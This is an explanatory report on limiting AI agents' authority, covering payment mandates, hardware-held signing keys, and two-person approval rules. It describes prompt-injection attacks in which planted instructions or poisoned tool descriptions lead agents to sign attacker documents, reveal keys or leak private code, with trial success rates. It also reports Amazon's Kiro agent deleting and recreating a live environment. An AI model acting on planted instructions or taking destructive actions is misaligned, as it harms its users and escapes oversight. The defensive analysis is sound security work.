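Another weakness is that software can enforce only some of the user's wishes. Mastercard gives the example of telling an agent to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. A computer can check the amount, payee and merchant, but descriptions such as the brand, colour or size only provide context, so an agent that buys a bad racket for $290 has probably stayed within its mandate.

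### What the FIDO groups have published

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced two lines of work on agents. A new Agentic Authentication group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, deals with how people delegate actions to agents. The existing payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which Google and Mastercard contributed.

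Neither group appears to have published a specification since. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists extensions, profiles and best practices as under development. In August, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still presented version 0.2 and stated that standardisation would continue at FIDO. McConvey's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (2026) reported that month that FIDO and the European project WE BUILD see the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), published in September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, described the main mechanisms as work still to be done.

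Seven months is not long for a standards body, but a company that needs mandates now has to choose between a draft that may change and its own format. If it writes its own, it would be sensible to borrow AP2's rule about unknown limits, so that old software refuses a new kind of limit instead of ignoring it.

### Keys that work only under set conditions

A mandate normally lasts until a fixed time, even if the person who signed it goes home an hour later. *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) proposes ending an agent's access as soon as set conditions stop holding. All three authors work at the security company WinMagic, and their proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has not adopted it.

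The agent's key stays in hardware and works only while the conditions hold, for example while the computer is running approved software. If a condition fails, the key stops working without anyone having to send the service a revocation message. The draft calls this "validity by presence", where presence means that all the conditions hold, not that a person is in the room. It discusses the user mainly in a short section on AI agents, which ties the agent's identity to the user's verified presence at the same device.

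This could usefully stop an agent's work on a laptop when the user walks away. It would not stop a connection that is already open, because the key authenticates only when a connection starts. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues suggest limiting how long connections last, or closing them with a separate signal. They also warn that copying a virtual machine can copy the key in its simulated security chip, unless the designer ties the key to one instance of the machine.

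An agent in the cloud has no user beside it. The draft would give the agent a short-lived permission for each request, tied to the agent's own hardware key. The draft also allows advance authorisation for work that continues while the user is unavailable, as an exception that designers should keep to a minimum. But an agent that works overnight needs that exception routinely, so it still needs something like a mandate.

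The owner's presence is also weak evidence of consent. In the GitHub demonstration, a key that required it would have worked normally throughout the leak, because the account's owner was there giving the agent its task. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues acknowledge that their credential shows that the right actor holds the key, but not that a person authorised the action or that the action is within scope. In *Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP*, Nikitin and O'Leary (August 2026) extended the idea to services that use OAuth.

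| Design | What the person agrees to | When the authority ends | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesan's Agent Authenticator | Services and actions, with a list that needs fresh approval | At expiry or revocation | Design only |
| AP2, human not present | Limits on a purchase and its payment | At expiry, ideally soon after the task | Version 0.2, with sample code |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Limits on purchases | After 24 hours to 30 days | Draft 0.1, with sample code |
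| Nguyen-Huu and colleagues' credentials | Nothing specific, since another system has to supply the permission | When a condition fails, at the key's next use | Individual IETF draft |

### Harm within the limits

The main objection to mandates is that an agent can do harm without breaking their rules. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* accepts this. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker, but argues that the limits strictly bound the worst case, even if an attacker persuades the agent to make a bad purchase.

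Tests support the objection. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports that prompt injection exposed several kinds of weakness in a working prototype of AP2's first version. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 and catalogued 48 threats, eight of which they rated high-risk in at least one configuration. They found no complete public deployment, so they built a testbed and demonstrated attacks for all eight. Their analysis assumed that attackers could not forge signatures or swap one mandate for another. The weak point was the information that shapes a purchase before anyone signs, such as product listings and messages from other agents. They conclude that a valid signature does not ensure that the purchase reflects what the user wanted.

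AP2's reply concerns the size of the loss rather than whether an attack succeeds, so this evidence doesn't refute it. The reply can be strong when the only thing at risk is money. Suppose a mandate lets an agent make 100 small payments a week, with a limit of $200 each and $1,000 in total. If there is a 1% chance that someone manipulates the agent that week and takes the whole $1,000, the expected loss is $10. Approving every payment by hand, at $2 each, would cost $200, which would not be worth it even if the approver caught every bad payment.

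That result depends on the limit on total spending. Without it, the same 100 payments could lose $20,000, and a manipulated agent could make more than 100. The limit also works only if someone outside the agent tracks the spending. AP2 forbids the shopping agent from signing overlapping purchases under one mandate, but it leaves payment companies free to decide whether to reject them. A designer who treats the agent as a potential attacker should make the payment company's check compulsory.

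The reply is much weaker for harm that no field in the mandate measures. In the example with two repositories, suppose shop-docs is private and shop-web is public. A planted instruction could get the agent to copy text from shop-docs into a pull request in shop-web. The mandate allows the agent to read shop-docs and write to shop-web, so the authenticator would sign every step. A shorter expiry would help little because the leak takes seconds. The developer could prevent the leak by never putting a private and a public repository in the same mandate, much as Invariant Labs recommended one repository per session.

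Some actions, such as publishing a package that thousands of companies install, can do serious damage even if the agent may do them only once. These should require a fresh touch of the security key each time. Opening a pull request is better suited to advance permission, because a person still has to accept the change before it takes effect.

Finally, mandates offer little protection unless people sign narrow ones. In AP2 the shopping agent drafts its own limits, so a manipulated agent could ask for a bigger budget than the task needs. People may also choose wide limits themselves to avoid interruptions, as many developers did with access tokens. Nobody knows yet how narrow people would make their mandates. A company can rely less on their judgement by having the service reject any mandate that exceeds a fixed ceiling, such as eight hours, $1,000 or three repositories, even when the signature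 is valid.

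## Keeping an agent's signing keys in a hardware security module

An agent that works under a mandate signs its own requests, so someone has to decide where to keep its private key. The same decision comes up when agents sign code changes, documents, software releases and other things that people rely on. Agents make many of these signatures when nobody is present, so a device that requires a touch won't work. An HSM suits this work, but other checks are needed to control what the agent signs.

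### How an HSM signs

Programs usually talk to an HSM through PKCS#11, a standard interface that also works with smart cards and other devices that hold keys.

1. The program opens a session with the HSM and logs in, normally with a PIN or password.
2. It asks the HSM to generate a key pair and to mark the private key as non-extractable. The HSM picks the private key with its own random number generator. It returns the public key and a handle, which is a reference number for the private key.
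3. The program hashes the document and sends the HSM the hash and the handle.
4. The HSM signs the hash and returns the signature.

In later sessions the program looks up the existing key instead of making a new one. The private key never enters the computer's memory, so an agent that could read every file and every running process still wouldn't find it. Stealing the handle doesn't help either, because it contains no key material and is useless outside its session (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026, *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*). An organisation can also import a key it already has, but this protects less because copies may survive wherever the key was kept before.

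In step 3, the HSM receives only a short hash of the document, so it will sign the hash of a malicious release just as it would any other.

### Who can reach the key

Four kinds of device keep keys in this way, and they differ mainly in which programs can request a signature. Buyers often compare them by certification, usually under FIPS 140 or Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

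| Device | Who can ask for a signature | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| HSM | Any program that can connect to it and log in | The module's hardware and firmware |
| TPM | Software on one computer, if it may use the key | The chip, but not the operating system around it |
| Smart card | Software on the computer that holds the card, once someone has entered the PIN | The card's chip, and sometimes the programs on it |
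| Cloud key service | Any program with the right cloud permission, often from anywhere | The provider's HSMs, but not the customer's permission settings |

No certificate in the table covers the program that requests signatures, and most of the danger with an agent comes from that program. A cloud key service is the easiest option to connect to an agent, but access to it may depend on a bearer secret, such as the cloud credentials on a developer's laptop. A thief who copies those credentials can't copy the key, but can use the service to sign data until someone revokes the credentials.

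A TPM limits requests to one machine, which is useful if the agent always runs there. A smart card is the only one of the four that a person can easily unplug and put away. But while it is plugged in and unlocked, most software on the computer may be able to use it.

### The key stolen from Microsoft

The best-known case of a copied signing key came to light in 2023. A China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens. TechTarget reports that the group broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, including US federal agencies.

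In Microsoft's original explanation, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, that contained the key. Staff moved the dump to a debugging system on the company's ordinary network, and the attackers reached it through an engineer's account.

In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this, saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. Its leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let key material leave the signing environment, and that the attackers then found it in the debugging system. Microsoft had not kept logs long enough to confirm the theft.

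Both versions require a copy of the key outside protected hardware. If the key had been non-extractable and inside an HSM, a crash dump could not have contained it.

However, an HSM would not have fixed two other mistakes. Microsoft had neglected to rotate its signing keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack*. The key was also for consumer accounts, but it gave access to business mailboxes because the mail system's developers wrongly assumed that a software library checked which accounts a key was valid for.

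Microsoft has since updated the library to make that check. The company also now generates, stores and automatically rotates its token-signing keys in its own HSM service, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing with Azure Confidential VMs Following Storm-0558 Breach* reports. About seven months after announcing the move to the HSM service, Microsoft said it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which protect the software that calls the HSM by shielding its memory from the host computer.

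### The rule for code-signing keys

Software publishers have had to keep their code-signing keys in hardware since 2023. A code-signing certificate links a public key to a publisher's name, so an operating system can check who released a program. The CA/Browser Forum (2022), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to require hardware that meets FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or Common Criteria EAL 4+. The ballot also allows cloud key services that use such hardware.

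Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) gives 1 June 2023 as the start date for the hardware requirement, after a second ballot changed the date. Before then, publishers with ordinary certificates could generate the key in software, which made it easy to share. Only extended validation certificates had stricter rules.

One older option let publishers use an uncertified USB token if they kept it apart from the signing computer until a signing session began, so someone had to fetch the token and plug it in. Today's rule requires better hardware but allows a key to stay online permanently, which is what an automated build system needs.

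The main change since then is in how long certificates can last. Encryption Consulting's *Understanding the CA/Browser Forum Code Signing Requirements* reports a maximum of 460 days for those issued from 1 March 2026.

An agent in a build system can comply with this rule and still sign malware. The rule governs where the key is kept and how long its certificate lasts, but the publisher decides which programs may request a signature and what they may submit for signing.

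### When the key itself is weak

A key also needs to be hard to guess. In October 2026 a researcher worked out the private keys of eight certificate authorities belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that one private key, which should have been a random 384-bit number, was 4, and that others were 56 and 115.

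In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is a fixed starting point multiplied by the private key, which is a number. Finding the private key from the public key is normally infeasible because there are so many possible numbers. But if the private key is four, anyone can find it, even if it is stored in an HSM, by trying one, two, three and four and checking which result matches the public key.

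The weak keys were created in April 2025 at a key ceremony, a formal, scripted session for generating important keys. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes a preliminary explanation that attributes them to a flaw in that day's script. According to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026), the script created the weak keys alongside the intended ones, and eMudhra found no evidence of misuse. Nobody noticed the problem for 18 months, and two independent audits missed it.

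Kumar (2026) reports in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* that two of the eight authorities were for code signing, so an attacker might have made malicious software appear to come from a trusted publisher. eMudhra revoked the certificates within 14 hours and is leaving the global website certificate business. Microsoft (2026) set 16 November as the date to start removing eMudhra's ten remaining root certificates from its products.

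Someone who sets up an agent's key can avoid this fairly easily. The HSM should generate the key with its standard command, and many HSM models can produce an attestation that they generated the key and that it is non-extractable. A second person can then use separate software to check that the certificate contains the public key named in the attestation.

### Five layers in front of the key

An agent that follows planted instructions is still a confused deputy, even if its key is strong and kept in certified hardware. Sambrook and Sovio, working at Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, published the most direct test of this problem in August 2026. They let agents request signatures through an MCP server and put a series of checks between the agent and the key.

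1. *Registration.* The operator, meaning the person who runs the agent, registers it in advance. An unregistered agent can't open a session.
2. *A session for each request from the user.* The session is encrypted, expires quickly and allows a set number of signatures. It also records the user's exact words before the agent reads anything else, and the agent can't change them afterwards.
3. *Fixed rules.* Ordinary software checks that the agent may use this tool, that it has signatures left and that the document is the expected one.
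4. *A language-model check.* A second model compares the request with the user's original words. It can block the request, let it through or refer it to a person.
5. *The hardware.* The key signs only if the request has passed everything above.

The system also marks a session once the agent fetches a web page. A person then has to approve each signature, since the page may have contained planted instructions. The server sets the mark, so a manipulated agent can't leave it out. The mark doesn't carry over to saved files, which is safe in the prototype only because its agents can't write files. A company that lets its agents write files would have to track the mark in the file system.

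### Registering the document before the agent reads anything

The most useful check is in the third layer. Before the agent starts, the operator computes the SHA-256 hash of the document to be signed and registers it. When the agent later requests a signature, the software hashes the document it has received and signs only if

SHA-256(document received) = registered hash.

Suppose a developer has reviewed a patch and asks an agent to apply and commit it unchanged. While working, the agent follows instructions planted in a bug report and requests a signature on a different patch. The software refuses to sign it because its hash doesn't match that of the reviewed patch.

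This guarantee is deterministic, meaning it doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. The planted text can change anything the agent does, but it can't change the registered hash, because the agent's tools don't include the command that registers hashes. To get another document signed, an attacker would need one with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make one.

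The operator must register the hash before the agent reads the bug report. Otherwise, the agent might already have altered the patch, and the check would protect the altered version. A signed approval also covers a hash, but it usually comes after the agent has proposed something. Because the operator decides in advance here, nobody has to interrupt the agent's work to ask for approval.

Sambrook and Sovio suggest using the same method for payments, by registering the amount and payee before an agent reads an invoice. That would work for the €4,900 payment to Halden if someone at the company already knew the price from the order. If the invoice were the only source, the company would have nothing trustworthy to register.

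The hash identifies the document but not the key, so an agent with several keys might sign the right document with the wrong one. Giving each session access to a single key would prevent this. The system also holds only one hash at a time, and each new one replaces the last. Otherwise, the agent could use a leftover hash from earlier in a batch to sign the earlier document instead of the current one.

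The bigger limitation is that the document has to exist before the agent starts. When a developer asks an agent to find and fix a bug, there is no patch to hash yet, and a large share of coding agents' work is like this. The system refers such requests to a person.

A short script is often better than an agent for signing a document that is already finished. Using an agent makes more sense when the signature is one step in a longer job, such as checking a contract, signing it and filing it. A software company could also split the work, with one agent preparing a release, a person reviewing it and registering its hash, and another agent signing and distributing it.

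### The trials

In the main experiment, Sambrook and Sovio gave an agent one of three signing tasks and planted one of four malicious instructions in what it read. Two of the instructions were to sign a different document, one was to sign another document before starting the task, and one was to read out a private key. They ran each of the 12 combinations four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), for a total of 144 trials with the protection and 144 without it.

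"Without it" had two meanings. For the three instructions about signing, the agent used the same keystore with the surrounding checks switched off, which tested whether keeping the key in a keystore prevents misuse by itself. For the instruction about reading the key, the agent had access to an ordinary folder containing a private key file, which measured how often an agent would give away a key it could read.

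| Planted instruction | Trials | Success without the protection | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Sign another document first | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Read out the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |
| All | 144 | 18.1% | 0% |

The keystore alone did not prevent misuse. In 18 of the 108 signing trials, the agent got the attacker's document signed even though nobody had copied the key.

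Qwen signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key, while DeepSeek signed the wrong document in 1 of 24 trials and revealed the key in 6 of 12. A company that tested its agent against only one kind of attack could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers put the malicious instructions in the descriptions of the agent's tools, as a compromised MCP server might. With a registered hash, successful attacks fell from 17 of 27 to none. The researchers also attacked the session system directly, for example by replaying old messages and trying to exceed the signature limit, and all 80 attempts failed. The language-model check was unreliable, but the guarantee did not depend on it.

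The protection doesn't seem to interfere with harmless tasks. Agents completed all 20 that they attempted, ten with the protection on and ten with it off. In four other runs, two with it on and two with it off, gpt-oss-120b read the input but never tried to sign.

### Speed

A signature took about 10 milliseconds with a software emulator and about 350 milliseconds with a TPM, where the chip's own signing time accounted for almost all of the total.

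| Keystore | Fixed rules only | With the language-model check |
|---|---|---|
| Software emulator | About 10 ms | About 1,070 ms |
| TPM | About 350 ms | About 1,410 ms |

These delays matter little for a task that takes an agent several minutes, and all are far shorter than the wait for a person. They matter more when many agents share one device. With 20 agents signing at once, the emulator needed 168 milliseconds per signature on average. The language-model check could handle fewer than one request a second, so the average wait grew to almost 24 seconds.

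The TPM performed worst. With 20 agents, signatures took 31 seconds on average and 67 of 100 requests failed. The chip was so slow that the agents' five-minute sessions expired before the agents had finished. The failures were safe, since a rejected request produces no signature, but one TPM is too slow for 20 busy agents. A dedicated HSM would probably be much faster, though Sambrook and Sovio did not measure one.

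### How far to trust the zero

The 0% result is much better evidence about the software than about hardware or people. The main trials used SoftHSM, an emulator that offers the same interface as an HSM but has no tamper resistance and keeps its keys in encrypted files on the computer's disk. Sambrook and Sovio also ran their software tests on a real TPM, and these passed, but they did not repeat the attacks there. They argue that the result would be the same because the rules don't depend on the device. This argument is convincing for the registered hash, because ordinary software compares it before the request reaches any hardware.

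These 36 trials add little evidence on whether the hardware prevents key theft. The planted instruction asked for a particular key file that the protected system didn't have, so the attack couldn't succeed. The case for using hardware to prevent theft rests on how the devices work.

The 18.1% also doesn't estimate how often real agents would fail. The researchers told the models to follow every instruction, to test the checks rather than the models' own caution. They also left out a fourth model, Minimax-M27, because it followed the planted instructions only once in 48 trials. Including it would lower the figure to 14.1%. The 48 trials were four repeats of the same 12 combinations, which is weaker evidence than 48 different attacks.

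The largest gap concerns requests for human approval. In one experiment, agents processed an inbox with no registered hash, and poisoned tool descriptions told them to sign the attacker's file. The attack succeeded in 56 of 60 trials without the protection and in none with it. However, nobody answered the system's approval requests, and it treated the timeout as a refusal. In the harmless inbox task, the test software approved the requests automatically.

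The system therefore always refused attacks and always approved honest requests, which no human approver would manage. If human approvers had caught half of the attacks, as assumed in the earlier worked example, about 28 of the 60 would have succeeded. The prototype also does not limit how many requests an approver receives.

Finally, the design assumes that the attacker doesn't control the operating system. An attacker who did could alter the software that enforces the rules. They still couldn't copy the key, but the HSM would sign whatever the altered software sent it.

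### Separate keys, limits and logs

An organisation that gives agents access to an HSM should create keys that only agents use. Developers often set up Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, to sign directly through a keystore. If an agent could run Git with the same key, it could bypass every check that Sambrook and Sovio built. They therefore recommend giving people and agents different keys and PINs, and not setting up direct signing on any computer that an agent can reach.

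Separate keys also make signatures more informative. A code host could accept an agent's signature on a proposed change but require a person's signature, made with a touch, before a release. If an agent misbehaves, the company can revoke its key without stopping everyone else's work. The prototype isn't quite ready for this use, because it signs a summary of each commit, and Git can't verify the result as an ordinary signature.

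The number of signatures needs a limit too. Someone misusing an HSM has to send it every signing request, so a limit can stop them, whereas a thief with a copied key can sign as often as they like on their own computer. In the trials, each session allowed 15 signatures and lasted five minutes. Since the agent gets a new session with each user request, a company should also set a daily limit for each key. An agent that normally signs 40 commits a day might have a limit of 60. Because even one malicious release is too many, a release key should need a registered hash or a fresh approval for every signature.

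Logs help people find the misuse that the limits allow. The prototype keeps ordinary logs, which anyone with enough access could edit, and Sambrook and Sovio recommend tamper-evident ones. The common method is a hash chain, in which each entry has a hash that also depends on the one before:

new hash = SHA-256(previous hash ‖ new entry).

Changing an old entry in the log changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the hashes or delete the latest entries, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that neither the agent nor the signing server can change. Each entry should record the document's hash, the key, the session, the user's original request and the name of anyone who approved it.

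If the HSM keeps its own count of signatures, an auditor can compare that count with the log. If the HSM had counted 412 signatures and the log had 411 entries, that would suggest that something had used the key by another route. The company should also keep the logs for at least as long as anyone relies on the signatures, since Microsoft's logs had expired by the time investigators needed to know how its key got out.

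## Requiring two people

Secure keys and accurate screens can't make up for a bad approver, so a service may refuse to act until a second person has approved. Requiring a second approval takes more time and can lock an organisation out of its own systems. It also often adds less protection than people expect, because the two approvers tend to make the same mistakes.

### What counts as two people

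Dual authorisation is the usual name for a two-person rule in computer security. The general form is a quorum, which engineers write as M of N, so "2 of 3" means any two of three approvers.

Requiring two people for a sensitive action is a much older idea than AI agents. The US military doesn't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon, and its missile crews launch by turning keys that are too far apart for one person to turn at the same time. Banks have long split vault combinations between two employees. Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* still lists a two-person rule for safes and high-security cages, with a separate card, key or PIN for each person.

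An approver who enters a PIN and touches a security key has used two factors but is still one person. The second factor makes it harder for a thief to pose as the approver, but it doesn't protect against the approver's own mistakes. Each approver should have a spare key, so the service has to count the people who approved rather than the valid signatures. Otherwise, one person could approve twice by using both keys.

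A second AI model can't replace the second person, because the same planted text might manipulate both models. The second model can still help by rejecting bad requests before they reach the approvers, as long as the service doesn't count its agreement towards the quorum.

Many software teams require someone other than the author to approve each code change. If an agent has its own account on the code host, the developer who runs the agent can approve its work, and the records will show an author and a reviewer even though only one person was involved. A team that wants two people involved has to require a reviewer other than that developer.

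### NIST's controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards that US government agencies and many companies choose from. Its main control on this subject, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve certain privileged commands or other actions, which each organisation selects. The guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* describes the control as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people can't easily collude. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for two people when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

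Two related controls cover actions that matter a great deal with agents. One requires two people for changes to chosen parts of a system, and *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* states that both must have the skills to judge whether the change is correct. The other, as worded in Tenable's *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit logs. This second control would have covered the cleaned-up firewall logs in the five governments' scenario.

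The requirement that approvers be skilled is easy to neglect. If an agent needs approval to restructure a database and the second approver is a finance manager, the manager can confirm little except that a colleague has already signed.

### How a service enforces the rule

With signed approvals, a two-person rule needs no new cryptography. For the €4,900 payment to Halden, the payment service would send the same record to two approvers on separate devices, and each would sign the record's hash with their own security key. Before paying, the service would check that both signatures cover the same record and come from different people. If anyone edited the record after the first approval, both people would have to approve it again. Otherwise, an agent could get one approval for a harmless version and the other for a harmful one.

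HSMs can enforce quorums too, either by collecting separate signatures from M people before carrying out a command, or by requiring a secret split among N smart cards so that any M cards can rebuild it. Adi Shamir published a method for splitting secrets this way in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Draw the line y = 7 + 5x and give the three people its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. The people with 12 and 22 can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step, and follow it back to 7 at x = 0. Someone with only one point can't, because a line through that point could cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, and use a curve instead of a line when M is more than two.

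Separate signatures are usually better for approving an agent's actions than cards that switch on an HSM. The signatures show who approved, and each covers one action. The cards approve a whole session, and until someone switches the HSM off, it may sign whatever a permitted program sends it.

Cloud providers sell similar controls under the name "multi-party approval". Google lets business customers require a second administrator to approve changes to sensitive settings such as two-step login. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets a customer name a team whose members must approve access to certain protected backups.

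All of these controls depend on who can change the rule. If one administrator can add an approver or reduce the number of required approvals from two to one, so can an agent with that administrator's permissions. Changing the quorum rule should require at least as many approvals as the actions it protects.

### Control of model weights

AI developers use the same rule to protect their models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model permanently. Anthropic announced in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, that it required two-party authorisation for access to model weights. An agent with one employee's permissions therefore can't fetch the weights by itself, even if someone has manipulated it.

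Requiring two people to approve access is practical only in unusual cases, such as an employee copying the weights to a new machine, because the servers that answer users' questions have to load the weights all day with nobody present. An intruder might take over one of these servers. Anthropic also described early limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The files are very large, so a low limit makes copying slow and gives staff time to notice.

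### The EU's rule for biometric identification

European law will soon require two people for one kind of decision based on AI. Paragraph 5 of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces on camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

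The requirement doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This wide exception covers some of the main uses of the technology, which are also among those where a false match can do the most harm.

The rule does not apply yet. Its start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment postponing it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

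The paragraph requires two people to verify the match separately, so a second official who sees only that a colleague has confirmed it hasn't verified it. The Act doesn't require a physical device, and its preamble suggests that recording the two checks in the system's logs could be enough.

### How much the second person adds

Suppose each approver misses 30% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is

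0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Two people would then miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3), less than a third of what one person misses. But the second 0.3 should be the chance that the second approver misses a request that the first has already missed. That chance is usually higher than 0.3, because a request that fooled one person is likely to be convincing.

A second approver helps less when both approvers rely on the same screen. Suppose that for 20 of every 100 bad requests, the screen shows both approvers a false description that neither could detect. If each approver still misses 30 in total, each misses 10 of the other 80, or 12.5%. Both miss all 20 disguised requests and, if their other mistakes are independent, about one of the rest (80 × 0.125 × 0.125 = 1.25). Two approvers therefore miss about 21% of bad requests, compared with 30% for one. At Bybit, all three signers used the same website, so a fourth signer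 using it would probably have changed nothing.

Approvers can also rely on each other. If the second approver examines only one request in four and otherwise trusts the first, the pair misses about 25% of bad requests. If the first approver also relaxes, knowing that someone else will check, and misses half of the bad requests, the pair misses about 41%, which is more than one careful person would miss alone. I doubt anyone has good figures for how often this happens with agents' requests, but such reliance clearly raises the miss rate.

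Some of this is avoidable. The approvers can use different devices that get the record directly from the service by separate routes. The service can hide the first decision until the second person has decided. It can also ask each approver to confirm something they know independently, such as whether the company ordered anything from Halden.

The earlier cost formula gives the possible loss above which a second approval is worth its cost. If one request in a thousand is bad and each approval costs $2, a second independent approver catches another 21% of bad requests, and the break-even loss is about $9,500. With the shared screen, the second approver catches only about 9% more, and the break-even loss rises to about $23,000. The formula leaves out dishonest approvers, who are a reason to require two people even when mistakes are rare.

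### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, went down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's regions in mainland China, according to the Financial Times. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times also reported that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that was normally required.

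Amazon blames user error rather than AI. It says someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The company says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It also says Kiro asks its user for authorisation by default. The Financial Times described a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that this one involved AWS is "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

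The two accounts differ mainly over what was to blame. Amazon accepts that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems, which suggests it also saw the lack of a second person as a weakness.

Peer review could have prevented the outage only if a second person had to approve the deletion itself. A colleague who approves an engineer's access sees someone with a problem to fix, and the agent may not decide to delete anything until after that approval.

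Amazon's retail business had outages in March 2026. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day rule requiring two reviews before changes to about 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial and the NDTV report could both be true if the rule covers every change to those systems, whether or not AI was used.

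Amazon says that only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer who checked the advice against the same wiki might well have agreed with it.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

A well-documented quorum protects the key at the top of the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers check that an address is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts with this key. ICANN, which coordinates the system, holds a ceremony every three months to use the key. The key is in HSMs inside one safe, and the smart cards that activate them are in deposit boxes inside another. Volunteers hold the keys to those boxes and fly in from around the world for the ceremonies. APNIC's *Drilling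 for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the volunteers, explains that an HSM needs at least three of seven cards.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, the lock on one of the safes failed during maintenance. A locksmith had to drill through it, which took about 20 hours over two days, according to Davies's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. The ceremony could still take place on 15 February, three days late, because three volunteers were able to stay.

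The four spare cards did not help when the safe jammed, but the delay was harmless because there was slack elsewhere in the system. In *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), IANA told users to expect no interruption of service and said the ceremony could move to a complete replica facility in Virginia if necessary.

Two months later the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling. Four of them handed over their credentials, and ICANN gave these to different members of its staff (ICANN, 2020). Only seven people attended in person, while the volunteers followed by video. The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of three, so that nobody would need to meet again that year.

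This kept the system running but weakened a safeguard. The volunteers are there partly so that ICANN's employees can't use the key without outsiders, but for one ceremony employees held enough credentials to do so. Giving the credentials to different people and streaming the event reduced the risk. An organisation that hasn't planned for absent approvers will probably weaken a similar safeguard to keep its system running, but in more of a hurry and with fewer people watching.

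### The lost election key

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its election for three directors and four officers. Members had voted online from 17 October to 16 November. Three trustees each held part of the key material, and the system needed all three parts, but one trustee lost theirs. Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, quotes the association's statement that this was "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and that recovering the result was technically impossible. The association ran the election again from 21 November to 20 December.

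It had required all three trustees so that no two could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out. For the second election, they required only two of the three trustees and wrote clearer procedures for looking after keys.

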